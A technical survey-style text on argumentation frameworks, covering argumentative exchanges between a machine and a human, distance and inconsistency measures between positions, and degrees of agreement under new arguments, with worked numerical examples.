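For the machine, c raises a to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and b stays at 0.4. The attack on e is stronger than the support by 0.92 − 0.4 = 0.52, so e has strength 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.336. For the human, d lowers a to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32, and f raises b to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The support for e is stronger than the attack by 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28, so e has strength 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.712. The machine's stance is negative and the human's is positive, and their strengths for e differ by 0.376.

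At step 1, the machine contributes the attack from a and the human contributes the support from b. Both agents already knew both relations, so nothing changes. At step 2, the machine contributes the support from c to a, which is new to the human.

Suppose the human is sceptical and gives c a base score of 0.2. Argument a then has an attacker of 0.6 and a supporter of 0.2, so its strength is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. Support for e now exceeds the attack on it by 0.12, and e falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.648. (Rago and colleagues print 0.32 for a, which is its old value. Their formula gives 0.48, and their figure of 0.648 for e depends on that value.) The human's stance is still positive.

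If the human trusts c completely and gives it a base score of 1, the support for a outweighs the attack by 0.4, and a rises to 0.88. The attack on e now outweighs its support by 0.28, so e falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.432. Both stances are now negative, so the exchange is resolved. The human would have changed sides at any base score for c above about 0.56. The machine's own score of 0.6 would have been just enough, putting e at 0.48.

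If the human stays at 0.648, the human can reply at step 3. Rago and colleagues consider two replies. In the first, the human points out that d attacks a, and the machine gives d a base score of 0.6, as the human does. For the machine, c and d now cancel out and a returns to its base score of 0.8. Because a still outweighs b, e rises only to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42. In the second, the human points out that f supports b, and the machine gives f a base score of 0.5. This raises b to 0.7 and e to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.546, so the machine changes sides.

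| Step | New relation | Base score given to the new argument | Machine's e | Human's e | Gap | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 0.336 | 0.712 | 0.376 | no |
| 2 | c supports a | 0.2 | 0.336 | 0.648 | 0.312 | no |
| 2, alternative | c supports a | 1 | 0.336 | 0.432 | 0.096 | yes, negative |
| 3, after 0.2 | d attacks a | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.648 | 0.228 | no |
| 3, alternative | f supports b | 0.5 | 0.546 | 0.648 | 0.102 | yes, positive |

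The human's argument d is stronger than their argument f (0.6 versus 0.5) but less effective. The machine can use c to defend the point that d attacks, but it has no argument against the point that f strengthens.

The size of the gap between two agents' strengths doesn't determine whether their stances conflict. For example, agents at 0.49 and 0.51 are in conflict, while agents at 0.51 and 0.99 are not. Rago and colleagues acknowledge the problem with close values and leave finer categories to later work. The gap also works only when both agents use comparable scales. Labellings have no scale, so they need a different kind of distance.

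### Five properties of an exchange

Rago and colleagues propose five properties that an exchange should have to serve as an explanation. An argument is pro if some path from it to e contains an even number of attacks, and con if some path contains an odd number.

- Connectedness: the exchange graph never contains an argument unconnected to the rest.
- Acyclicity: it never contains a cycle.
- Contributor irrelevance: if two exchanges begin with the same agents and end with the same exchange graph, every agent ends with the same stance in both, whoever contributed each relation and in whatever order.
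- Resolution representation: the exchange is resolved, and the graph contains a pro argument if any agent's stance rose and a con argument if any agent's stance fell.
- Conflict representation: the exchange is unresolved, and the graph contains both pro and con arguments.

Rago and colleagues state that every exchange has the first three properties by design. Connectedness and acyclicity follow from the definition of the exchange graph, but contributor irrelevance needs a further assumption. The proof shows that the agents end with the same arguments and relations but does not mention base scores. The two versions of step 2 begin with the same agents and end with the same graph, yet the human's stance is positive in one and negative in the other, because the human gave c different scores. Contributor irrelevance holds if each agent would give a newly learned argument the same score regardless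 of when it learned the argument or from whom. Rago and colleagues suggest that the score might reflect trust in the contributor, which would break this assumption.

Even with fixed scores, contributor irrelevance is weaker than order-independence, because it applies only when exchanges end with the same graph. Suppose the human would give c a score of 1 and the machine would give f a score of 0.5. If the machine speaks first at step 2, it contributes c and both agents end up against e. If the human speaks first, it contributes f, which raises the machine's strength for e to 0.546, and both end up in favour. Each exchange stops as soon as the stances match, so neither agent contributes the argument that would have reopened the disagreement.

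The other two properties depend on the agents. A resolved exchange has resolution representation if every agent uses DF-QuAD. This excludes, for example, an agent that raises its opinion of a claim when somebody attacks it. An unresolved exchange has conflict representation if both agents contribute something and follow the greedy behaviour described below. The same is true of the counterfactual behaviour if both agents also use DF-QuAD.

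### Which argument to contribute

Rago and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a contribution. A shallow agent contributes several of its strongest direct attacks on e or supports for e together, up to a fixed maximum, as most one-shot explanations do. A greedy agent contributes one relation per turn, choosing the strongest argument that helps its side anywhere in the exchange graph. A counterfactual agent also contributes one relation per turn, but it applies its own base scores to the exchange graph to calculate how much each possible contribution would change e's strength, and chooses the one with the largest effect.

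At step 3, a greedy human picks d because it is the stronger argument. A counterfactual human starts with the four public arguments, e, a, b and c, which give e a strength of 0.216 by its own scores. Adding d would raise this to 0.432 and adding f to 0.456, so this human picks f. It uses its own scores to estimate the machine's, which it cannot see.

The experiments simulated both the machine and the human. For each run, the program generated a tree of 30 arguments, each with up to six others pointing to it. Each argument other than e also had a 50% chance of a second arrow, and half of all the arrows were attacks. Each agent received a random part of this graph with 15 arguments, random base scores, and one of four methods for calculating strengths. The program repeated this until the two agents disagreed about e, and ran 1,000 exchanges for each setting.

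The simulated human gave each new argument it learned a random base score, and in some settings the program subtracted a fixed amount from this score to imitate confirmation bias. Each machine gave all new arguments the same score, between 0 (ignoring them) and 1 (fully accepting them). The human only listened to shallow machines but argued back against the others as a counterfactual agent.

| Machine | Machine's score for new arguments | Human's bias | Exchanges resolved | Resolved with the machine's initial stance | Contributions that were the most effective available |
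|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shallow, up to 1 argument | | 0 | 5.4% | 100% | 45.4% |
| shallow, up to 4 | | 0 | 13.9% | 100% | 58.1% |
| shallow, up to 4 | | −0.2 | 8.6% | 100% | 58.0% |
| greedy | 0 | −0.2 | 18.8% | 79.3% | 35.7% |
| greedy | 0.5 | −0.2 | 42.2% | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| greedy | 1 | −0.2 | 55.5% | 20.4% | 38.2% |
| counterfactual | 0.5 | −0.2 | 48.4% | 41.5% | 50.5% |

The fifth column counts only the resolved exchanges. The last column counts the machine's contributions that would have moved the human's strength for e furthest in the direction the machine was arguing for.

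The share of resolved exchanges rose significantly as the maximum number of arguments a shallow machine could present at once increased from one to three, then levelled off. Confirmation bias reduced the share, to 5.3% at the strongest setting of −0.4.

Greedy machines resolved 18.8% of exchanges and shallow ones 8.6% when facing the same bias. Part of the difference may come from the human, who argued back in one case and stayed silent in the other, and part comes from the machine giving more arguments. When limited to four arguments, the greedy machine resolved 11.9%, still significantly more than the shallow machine, but when limited to three it resolved 9.8%, which was not significantly more.

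The largest gains came from having the machine give more credence to the human's arguments. Raising its score for new arguments from 0 to 1 nearly tripled the number of resolved exchanges. Multiplying the two columns shows that the machine's initial stance prevailed in about 149, 133 and 113 of every 1,000 exchanges at scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. All the extra agreement therefore came from exchanges in which that stance did not prevail. This is welcome if the human is right, but neither agent is right or wrong in the simulation, so a high resolution rate is not evidence of good conclusions.

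Comparing the greedy and counterfactual machines, both of which gave new arguments a score of 0.5, tests whether the strongest argument is the best one to use. The counterfactual machine chose the most effective contribution 50.5% of the time and resolved 48.4% of exchanges, compared with 37.5% and 42.2% for the greedy machine. Both differences were statistically significant. The machine's stance prevailed in about 201 exchanges out of 1,000, up from 133, so here the extra agreement did come from persuading the human. Still, the counterfactual machine missed the most effective contribution about half the time because it evaluated each argument using its own scores, not those of the human it was trying to convince.

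## Measuring how far apart two positions are

Agents that score arguments from 0 to 1 can measure how far apart they are on an argument by subtracting one score from the other, while agents that label arguments in, out or undecided need a distance between whole labellings. Booth and colleagues had two uses in mind for such a distance. An agent that has to change its mind about one argument may want to change the rest of its position as little as possible, and a group may want a collective position close to those of its members.

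Their distances compare complete labellings of a single framework that all the agents share, so they measure the disagreement that remains after the agents have disclosed all their arguments. The joint framework of the bridge example has only one complete labelling, so the distance between P and O is 0 once both know all four arguments.

### Conditions on a distance

Let S, T and U be complete labellings of the same framework, and let d(S, T) be the distance from S to T. Booth and colleagues start with the four conditions that define a metric, the standard mathematical notion of distance:

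- d(S, S) = 0: a position is at no distance from itself.
- d(S, T) > 0 if S ≠ T: different positions are some distance apart.
- d(S, T) = d(T, S): the distance is the same in both directions (symmetry).
- d(S, T) ≤ d(S, U) + d(U, T): a detour through U is never shorter (the triangle inequality).

Podlaszewski (2015) questions two of these conditions in his thesis *Poles Apart*, which extends his work with Booth. Symmetry may be wrong for opinions, because it may be far easier to make an agent doubt its opinion than to bring a doubting agent to a firm one. The triangle inequality is a property of space, and its meaning for labellings is unclear. He keeps both conditions as a reference point without insisting on them.

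The four conditions also exclude very few functions. A function that returns 0 for identical labellings and 1 for any two different ones satisfies them all. Booth and colleagues therefore add two conditions that compare a smaller change with a larger one. Given a starting position S and two alternatives, T₁ and T₂, each condition requires d(S, T₁) < d(S, T₂) in certain cases.

- Disagreement monotonicity applies if, for every argument x, T₁(x) = S(x) or T₁(x) = T₂(x). In other words, T₂ makes every change to S that T₁ makes, and at least one more.
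- Betweenness monotonicity also applies if, for some arguments, T₁(x) is undecided while S(x) and T₂(x) differ. It treats undecided as a point on the way from in to out, so an agent that stops there has moved less than one that goes all the way.

### Three ways of counting

The simplest distances add up a penalty for each argument that two labellings label differently. They vary only in the penalties they assign to a hard conflict, where one agent labels an argument "in" and the other labels it "out", and to a soft conflict, where exactly one of the agents labels it "undecided".

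The three-argument example has three complete labellings: L₁ has A and C in and B out, L₂ has B in and A and C out, and L₃ leaves all three undecided. On all three arguments, L₁ is in hard conflict with L₂ and in soft conflict with L₃.

| Distance | Hard conflict | Soft conflict | L₁ to L₂ | L₁ to L₃ | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | positive distance, triangle inequality, both monotonicity conditions |
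| Hamming | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | betweenness monotonicity |
| Refined Hamming | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | none |

Incompatibility gives a rough idea of how hard it would be for an agent to defend the other's position in public. An agent can more easily keep quiet about an argument it accepts, or endorse one on which it has no opinion, than endorse one it rejects. The measure puts L₁ and L₃ at distance 0 although they are different positions. It also breaks the triangle inequality, because L₃ is at distance 0 from both L₁ and L₂, while L₁ and L₂ are at distance 3 from each other.

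Hamming distance is the number of arguments with different labels. It violates betweenness monotonicity because a labelling L₃ can lie between L₁ and L₂ on every argument and still be as far from L₁ as L₂ is. Refined Hamming distance corrects this by giving a hard conflict twice the weight of a soft one.

The choice between Hamming distance and refined Hamming distance can change what an agent should do. In an example from Booth and colleagues, three arguments attribute global warming to volcanoes, the sun and human activity, and each attacks the other two. A diplomat accepts the argument about human activity until a new government forbids it. The diplomat can then accept the volcano argument instead, which reverses two labels and leaves the sun argument rejected, or become undecided about all three. Switching to volcanoes is the smaller change by Hamming distance (2 against 3) but the larger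 by refined Hamming distance (4 against 3).

The six conditions do not determine which change is smaller. If a soft conflict counts as 1, they allow a hard conflict to count as anything above 1 and up to 2. The switch counts as two hard conflicts, so it is the smaller change whenever a hard conflict counts as less than 1.5. Whoever sets this value has to decide how much worse it is to reverse an opinion than to suspend it.

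### One dispute counted many times

All three distances add up the differences between labels over every argument, whether or not the labels are independent. In the three-argument example, C always has the same label as A, and B always has the opposite one. L₁ and L₂ differ on one choice, whether to accept A or B, but refined Hamming distance counts it three times.

Without C, the distance from L₁ to L₂ would be 4. Each further argument whose only attacker is B would add another 2, even though its label follows from B's. To prevent this, Podlaszewski proposes a condition called indifference to peripheral issues, under which adding an argument whose only attacker is already in the framework should leave all distances unchanged. Without this condition, an agent could make two positions look further apart by spelling out consequences of a point already in dispute.

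Counting this way can also make unequal disagreements look equal. Booth and colleagues describe a framework with eight arguments in three unconnected groups, a group of four and two pairs. Within each group, the label of any one argument determines the others. Suppose one agent reverses every label in the group of four and another reverses every label in both pairs. Each has reversed four labels, so every distance in the table puts them equally far from the starting position, even though the first agent has changed its answer to one question and the second to two.

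One possible repair uses an idea from the logician Dov Gabbay. A set of arguments is critical if any two complete labellings that agree on the set agree everywhere, and minimal if it contains no smaller critical set. In the eight-argument framework, taking one argument from each group gives a minimal critical set. If the distance adds up refined Hamming costs over only those arguments, reversing the group of four gives a distance of 2 and reversing both pairs gives a distance of 4.

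The trouble is that a framework can have several minimal critical sets, and they can give different answers. In the global warming example, the labels of any two arguments determine the third, so there are three such sets:

| Critical set | From volcanoes to the sun | From volcanoes to human activity |
|---|---|---|
| volcanoes, sun | 4 | 2 |
| volcanoes, human activity | 2 | 4 |
| sun, human activity | 2 | 2 |

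The three theories have the same place in the graph, so a distance should not depend on which is which. The first two sets give opposite rankings, and even the third gives 4 for a move from the sun to human activity. Podlaszewski tries combining the results from all the minimal critical sets. Taking the smallest result breaks the triangle inequality, and adding the results violates indifference to peripheral issues. Taking the largest avoids both problems.

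Minimal critical sets can also leave out too much. Suppose v and w attack each other, x and y attack each other, and both w and x attack z. The label of z follows from the others, so no minimal critical set contains it. One pair of agents has opposite labels for all five arguments. A second pair has opposite labels for v, w, x and y, but both agents reject z, one because of w and the other because of x. Every minimal critical set gives the same distance for both pairs, although only the first pair disagrees about z.

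### Counting issues

Booth and colleagues solve these problems by grouping arguments into issues. Two arguments belong to the same issue if they have the same label in every complete labelling, or if each is always in exactly when the other is out. The issue-based distance takes one argument from each issue and adds up the differences between the two positions' labels. Any argument can represent its issue, because if two complete labellings conflict on one of the issue's arguments, they have the same kind of conflict, hard or soft, on all the others.

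| Framework and positions | Issues | Refined Hamming | Issue-based, same costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three arguments, L₁ to L₂ | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Three arguments, L₁ to L₃ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Eight arguments, group of four reversed | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Eight arguments, both pairs reversed | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Global warming, one theory to another | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Five arguments, all reversed | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Five arguments, all but z reversed | 3 | 8 | 4 |

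With refined Hamming costs, the measure satisfies all six conditions and gives the same result for frameworks that differ only in the names of their arguments. Podlaszewski proves that it is also unaffected by peripheral issues. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (2016) uses a simpler version that counts the issues on which two labellings disagree, so hard and soft conflicts have equal weight.

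The issue-based distance still double counts some disagreement. In the five-argument framework, it treats z as a separate issue, although the disputes between v and w and between x and y together determine z's label. Booth and colleagues wanted to discount disagreement that merely spreads from one argument to another, but the distance does this only when a single argument determines the other's label exactly.

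Finding the issues also requires knowing how labels vary across all complete labellings, and there can be very many. Ten separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The definition also covers only complete labellings, but an agent's opinion may break the labelling rules. Podlaszewski extends it by dividing the difference between the two labels of each argument by the size of the argument's issue, then adding up the results. For example, an agent that labels A in and both B and C out is at distance 2/3 from L₁, because their labels differ by 2 on one of the issue's three arguments.

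### Different graphs and human judgements

When agents disagree about which arguments attack which, their graphs differ and a labelling distance does not apply. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* compares graphs over the same arguments one link at a time. Any two of attack, support and no link differ by 2. A third type of link, called dependent, differs from each of these by 1. The distance between two graphs is the sum of these differences over all links.

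Suppose, as before, that P recognises an attack only when it contradicts a premise, and O also recognises attacks between opposite conclusions. If they know only a and b, O's graph contains the attack from b to a and P's does not, so the distance is 2. The distance would also be 2 if P thought that b supported a, which seems a much worse misunderstanding.

Either kind of distance may differ from what people mean by similar opinions. In *How Intuitive Is It?*, Brenneis and Mauve tested seven distance functions against a survey in which untrained people judged whose attitudes were closer, with about 40 answers per scenario. The attitudes included how strongly someone agreed with a statement and how important they considered each argument. From the statistically significant answers, Brenneis and Mauve derived 22 comparisons that a good function should reproduce.

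The best function, a p-metric, reproduced 21 of the 22 comparisons. It adds up differences in opinion and importance, each raised to a power p. The cosine and Soergel distances each reproduced 20. The worst function, which reproduced 8, was modelled on websites that match voters with parties and ignored the arguments behind each position. Brenneis and Mauve report each function with the settings that worked best on these same 22 comparisons, so small differences between the leading functions mean little.

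The survey partly supports refined Hamming distance, since people placed a neutral opinion between a positive and a negative one. But they judged an unknown opinion to be as far from either as the two are from each other. An agent that has weighed the evidence and remains undecided therefore differs from one that has said nothing. A program that labels both "undecided" will underestimate how far away the silent one may be.

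### Conflict in the evidence

A graph can be full of conflict while everyone agrees about it. The vocabulary hides this, because Amgoud and Ben-Naim, in *Measuring Disagreement in Argumentation Graphs*, use "disagreement measure" for the amount of conflict in a graph, whoever holds which view. Hunter (2017), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs*, calls it inconsistency. He requires a measure to be 0 for a graph without attacks and to stay the same when somebody adds an argument with no attacks to or from it. These are four of his measures, applied to the two recurring examples:

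| Measure | Bridge example | Three-argument example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 3 | 3 |
| Number of cycles | 0 | 1 |
| Number of preferred extensions, minus one | 0 | 1 |
| Arguments that the grounded extension neither contains nor attacks | 0 | 3 |

The bridge example has as many attacks as the other example, but it settles the status of every argument. In the three-argument example, two agents that both adopt L₁ are at distance 0, but the graph is as inconsistent as before.

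The measures can also move in opposite directions. If somebody adds an unattacked argument that attacks B, the dispute ends, because the only preferred extension now consists of A, C and the new argument. The last two measures fall to 0, but the number of attacks rises to 4, as if the conflict had grown.

Hunter intends such measures to guide research. Security analysts with conflicting reports about a country at risk of civil war could measure the inconsistency of their argument graph, look for the facts that would reduce it most, and stop when it is low enough. This can be useful even if the analysts don't disagree with each other.

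One of the measures Hunter reviews also grades individual attacks, which Dung's graph treats alike. It applies to arguments whose premises are logical formulas. A model of an argument's premises assigns true or false to each basic statement so that all the premises are true. The Dalal distance between two models is the number of basic statements to which they give different values. The degree of an attack is the smallest Dalal distance between a model of one argument's premises and a model of the other's, divided by the number of basic statements in the two sets of premises.

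Suppose an argument for the bridge has three premises: the bridge is open, toll-free and the shortest route.

| Premise of the counterargument | Degree |
|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | 1/3 |
| At least one of the three premises is false | 1/3 |
| The bridge is closed and has a toll | 2/3 |
| All three premises are false | 1 |

The degree is 0 exactly when the two sets of premises are consistent with each other. Because it depends only on premises and is the same in both directions, it does not show which argument attacks which. Irrelevant details can also change it. For example, adding "it is raining" to the counterargument's premise that the bridge is closed brings the number of basic statements to four and lowers the degree from 1/3 to 1/4, though the conflict is the same.

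### Disagreement between sets of beliefs

Agents may also have sets of beliefs that nobody has turned into a graph. Potyka (2018), in *Measuring Disagreement among Knowledge Bases*, considers the obvious method of putting everyone's beliefs in one set and measuring its inconsistency, but this loses track of who believes what.

In his example, three political parties have views on whether to increase the wealth of firms (f), the wealth of households (h) and wages (w):

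- Party 1 supports f and w, and believes that f requires w.
- Party 2 supports w and h, and believes that w requires h.
- Party 3 supports f, opposes w, and believes that w rules out f.

Their only conflict is over w. If party 2 adopts party 3's belief that w rules out f, its views then imply opposition to f, which creates a second conflict. The combined set of beliefs and its inconsistency stay the same.

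Potyka's alternative measures disagreement by how well the best compromise satisfies the parties. A compromise assigns a probability to each possible state of affairs. A party's satisfaction is the lowest probability that the compromise gives any of the party's beliefs, and disagreement is 1 minus the highest average satisfaction that any compromise achieves.

For the original parties, the best compromise makes f, w and h all certain. Parties 1 and 2 are fully satisfied and party 3 not at all, so the average satisfaction is 2/3 and the disagreement is 1/3. After the change, the same compromise doesn't satisfy party 2 at all either. A better compromise gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three states: all three goals, all except f, and all except w. The parties' satisfaction is then 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the average is 5/9 and the disagreement rises to 4/9, or about 0.44.

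The measure also depends on how many agents hold each position. If one agent believes that the bridge is open and another believes it is closed, their disagreement is 1/2. If 99 agents believe it is open and one believes it is closed, the disagreement is 1/100. Potyka proves that many measures that combine the agents' beliefs into one set cannot fall in this way, because adding beliefs to a set never makes it less inconsistent by those measures.

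Even this measure does not isolate disagreement between agents, because it also counts contradictions within a single agent's beliefs. Suppose two agents each believe both that the bridge is open and that it is closed. Their beliefs are identical, but no compromise can satisfy either agent to a degree above 1/2, so their disagreement is 1/2. Potyka's definition requires a value above 0 here, because it allows 0 only when all the beliefs are consistent together. A designer who wants to measure only conflict between agents has to check each agent's consistency first. Computation time grows quickly with the number of basic statements, but the method works well with many agents.

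### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what the number is for.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Could one agent defend the other's position in public? | incompatibility |
| How many verdicts on individual arguments differ? | Hamming distance |
| How much separates two reasonable positions on the same evidence? | issue-based distance with refined Hamming costs |
| Do the agents read the arguments differently? | distance between graphs |
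| How much does the evidence leave open? | extension-based inconsistency |
| How well could one compromise satisfy agents with different beliefs? | Potyka's measure |

Hamming distance is still used despite its faults. For example, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) uses it to compare labellings. Hamming distance is easy to compute and explain, and its double counting does little harm if every argument matters to the user in its own right.

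Under any of these measures, the raw number is hard to interpret without knowing how many arguments there are. A refined Hamming distance of 6 is the maximum for three arguments but a small difference for a hundred. People also seem to judge similarity by the proportion of arguments shared. In the survey by Brenneis and Mauve, Alice gave one argument for a position, Bob gave the same one and a second, and Charlie gave both of Bob's and a third. Bob differs from each of the others by one argument, but people judged him closer to Charlie, with whom he shares two arguments, than to Alice, with whom he shares one.

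Dividing by the largest possible value helps, but that value can be defined in more than one way. In the global warming example, the refined Hamming distance for three arguments could be at most 6, but no two complete labellings are more than 4 apart. Two agents with rival theories are therefore 2/3 or 1 apart, depending on the divisor. Potyka's measure has the same problem. When each agent's beliefs are consistent but contradict every other agent's, the result is 1/2 for two agents and 2/3 for three. He suggests multiplying by n/(n − 1) for n agents, which gives 1 in both cases.

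Rescaling cannot make up for a missing topic. In another of Potyka's examples, 100 people review a restaurant. 97 like the food and service, and 3 dislike both. Only two mention the interior design, and they disagree about it. His formula gives a disagreement of 0.04 (he prints 0.03), although opinion on the design is evenly split. An owner deciding whether to redecorate would learn nothing from the overall figure.

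The same thing happens with labellings. Two jurors who agree on 20 side issues and disagree on the verdict differ on only one issue in 21. In the five-argument framework, two agents can disagree about v, w, x and y and still both reject z. If z is the plan they have to decide on, these agents have no practical disagreement. Kampik and Nieves include the topic in their definition of an agreement scenario, which consists of a framework, the arguments on which the agents want to agree, and the semantics each agent uses. Once the topic is fixed, it makes sense to ask how well one position fits every agent and whether their agreement lasts when somebody adds an argument.

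## Measuring conflict from one move to the next

Agents revise their positions as arguments arrive, and an observer can follow the change by recomputing the distance between those positions after every move. In the bridge example, suppose each agent labels the arguments uttered so far, using what it has heard and what it already knew. Refined Hamming distance adds 2 for each argument that one agent accepts and the other rejects, so it is at most twice the number of arguments uttered.

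| Latest move | P accepts | O accepts | Distance | Largest possible | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | none of them | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| b | a | b | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| c | a, c | b | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| d | b, d | b, d | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The raw distance triples over the first three moves because there is more to disagree about, although P and O are no further apart on whether to use the bridge. The share corrects for this growth and stays at its maximum until the fourth move ends the dispute. An observer could not tell from either number that the agents are about to agree. Argument c even raises the distance, though it moves the dispute forward by giving O a reason to mention the renewal.

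Graded strengths can show progress sooner than labels. In the earlier exchange between a machine and a human, the gap between their strengths narrowed while they still disagreed. Labels tend to change abruptly, because adding one argument to the end of a chain can reverse the labels of all the arguments before it.

The conflict measured in the table comes from what P and O privately know, so a referee can compute the distances only if both agents report their positions honestly. The transcript alone is not enough, because the public arguments have exactly one complete labelling after each move, and two agents that reasoned only from those arguments would always be at distance 0.

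### How well one position fits every agent

When there are more than two agents, or when they cannot fully agree, it helps to ask how well a single proposal would suit everyone. Kampik and Nieves base their degrees of agreement on this question. They have in mind what managers call "disagree and commit", where people who still disagree choose a course of action and stick to it.

Their measure compares two sets of arguments, E and S, on a topic T. The similarity is the share of topic arguments on which the sets give the same verdict, either because both contain the argument or because both leave it out:

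h(E, S, T) = (|T ∩ E ∩ S| + |T \ (E ∪ S)|) / |T|

If the topic is empty, the similarity is 1. An agent's satisfaction with a proposal S is the similarity between S and whichever of the agent's extensions comes closest to it. The group then has three degrees of agreement:

- The minimal degree is the satisfaction of the least satisfied agent under the proposal that treats this agent best.
- The mean degree is the highest average satisfaction that any proposal achieves.
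- The median degree is the highest median satisfaction that any proposal achieves.

The earlier example had three agents with different semantics and three topic arguments, which we can call x, y and z. The stage agent accepts all three arguments, the preferred agent accepts only y and z, and the grounded agent accepts none.

| Proposal | Stage agent | Preferred agent | Grounded agent | Lowest | Mean | Median |
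|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
| y, z | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
| none | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 4/9 | 1/3 |

No other proposal does better, so the minimal degree is 1/3 and the mean and median degrees are 2/3. The proposal {y, z} also matches the majority verdict on each argument. When every agent has a single extension, the majority verdict always gives the highest mean, because the mean rises with the number of matching verdicts on each argument.

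Outliers affect the three degrees differently. If nine agents accept both arguments of a two-argument topic and a tenth accepts neither, the median degree is 1, the mean degree is 0.9 and the minimal degree is 1/2.

Kampik and Nieves also define a similarity that ignores arguments both sides leave out. It divides the number of topic arguments in both sets by the number in at least one. They mistakenly report the same three degrees for it. Under this measure, only the empty proposal gives the grounded agent a satisfaction above 0, and it gives the other two agents 0. The minimal degree is therefore 0 and the mean degree 5/9.

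Similarity does not distinguish a rejected argument from an undecided one. In the three-argument example, an agent that leaves everything undecided has similarity 1/3 to {A, C} and 2/3 to {B}, only because {B} accepts fewer arguments. Refined Hamming distance puts the agent equally far from both.

Satisfaction also depends on the closest extension, not the one the agent has adopted. Two agents that both use preferred semantics on that framework have {A, C} and {B} as extensions, so either set satisfies both completely and their degree of agreement is 1, even if one has settled on {A, C} and the other on {B}. The degrees measure what agents could accept, which suits a group choosing a course of action, but they would show no disagreement between the jurors who read the same evidence differently.

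A proposal can be any subset of the topic, including one that contradicts itself. Suppose A and B attack each other, the topic is {A, B}, one agent accepts only A and another accepts only B. The minimal degree is then 1/2, and the group can reach it by accepting neither argument or by accepting both.

### Tracing disagreement to a value

The same scheme covers agents with different values, since each agent's ranking of values determines which attacks it drops. An example from Kampik and Nieves uses the bridge framework with one extra attack, from a back to b. One agent ranks a's value above b's, another ranks b's above a's, and a third ranks c's above d's. Their preferred extensions are {a, d}, {b, d} and {a, c, d}, respectively. With all four arguments as the topic, the minimal degree of agreement is 1/2 and the other two degrees are 3/4. The proposal {a, d} achieves all three.

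To find out how much a value contributes to the disagreement, they delete it from every ranking and recompute the degrees. Without b's value, the minimal, mean and median degrees rise to 3/4, 11/12 and 1, increases of 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4. Part of this gain arises because the first two agents now have no preference between a and b, so each has both {a, d} and {b, d} as extensions and is satisfied by either.

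The example, read as the parcel dispute, also shows a weakness of dropping attacks. The third agent accepts both that the notice has expired and that the city renewed it this morning, because its ranking cancels the attack between these two claims. Kampik and Nieves mention that other accounts of preferences handle such conflicts more carefully.

### What new arguments do to an agreement

When agents commit to a partial agreement, it matters whether that agreement will hold after the next argument. Kampik and Nieves model a continuing dialogue as a series of normal expansions. A normal expansion adds arguments, with any attacks to or from them, but does not change the attacks among the old arguments. Only new arguments can be added to the topic, and every agent keeps its semantics. The agreement delta is the absolute difference between the degree of agreement before and after an expansion.

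Suppose x, y and z start out unattacked, so all three agents accept them and every degree is 1. Adding the two self-attacking arguments lowers the degrees to 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so the delta is 2/3 for the minimal degree and 1/3 for each of the others.

New arguments can also end a disagreement. Take the three-argument example with the topic {A, B} and two agents that rank the values of A and B in opposite orders. All three degrees are 1/2. If someone adds D, which attacks A, and neither agent ranks A's value above D's, both agents accept B and D, and all three degrees rise to 1. The delta is 1/2, but because it is an absolute value, a drop of the same size would give the same delta.

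To limit such changes, Kampik and Nieves use relaxed versions of monotony, the property of ordinary logic that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Each relaxed principle sets its own condition, and a semantics satisfies the principle if every extension of the old framework that meets the condition is contained in some extension of the new one.

Weak cautious monotony applies when no new argument attacks a member of E. Preferred semantics satisfies it because E already defends itself against its old attackers and acquires no new ones. Grounded semantics does too, because the rounds that built E still add the same arguments.

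Under stage semantics, a new argument can force an agent to give up a position that the new argument doesn't attack. Stage semantics chooses conflict-free sets that, together with the arguments they attack, cover as much of the framework as possible. If x and y attack each other, the stage extensions are {x} and {y}. If a self-attacking argument z is then added, and y attacks z, only {y} remains, because it now covers more than {x}. An agent that had settled on x has to give it up.

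Weak cautious monotony lets P and O correct a mistake. Once c is public, the extension is {a, c}. The new argument d attacks c, so the principle no longer requires them to keep a.

Another principle, strong relaxed monotony, allows agents to abandon E only if an extension of the new framework contains a strong attacker of E, meaning one that a conflict-free set can defend without relying on the attacker itself. Neither this principle nor weak cautious monotony is always stricter. If a new argument defends an old attacker of E without attacking E itself, strong relaxed monotony can allow agents to abandon E where weak cautious monotony does not. Suppose the agents have accepted the plan to use the bridge and then receive two reports. According to one, a flood has closed the bridge. According to the other, there is no flood and workers have closed it for repairs. The reports attack each other,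 and both attack the plan. Each report's only defence against the other is itself, so neither is a strong attacker, and under strong relaxed monotony the agents must keep the plan.

Under complete, preferred, grounded and stage semantics, the plan is no longer accepted in this example. Of the semantics Kampik and Nieves define, only naive semantics satisfies the strong principle. Its extensions are the maximal conflict-free sets, and a conflict-free set stays conflict-free if no attacks are added between existing arguments.

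Agents can still commit to the strong principle whatever semantics they use. After each expansion, an agent checks whether its own semantics would violate the principle. If so, it switches to a substitute that satisfies the principle and stays as close as possible to its original conclusions on the topic. In the example with self-attacking arguments, the preferred and grounded agents go back to accepting x, y and z, and every degree stays at 1.

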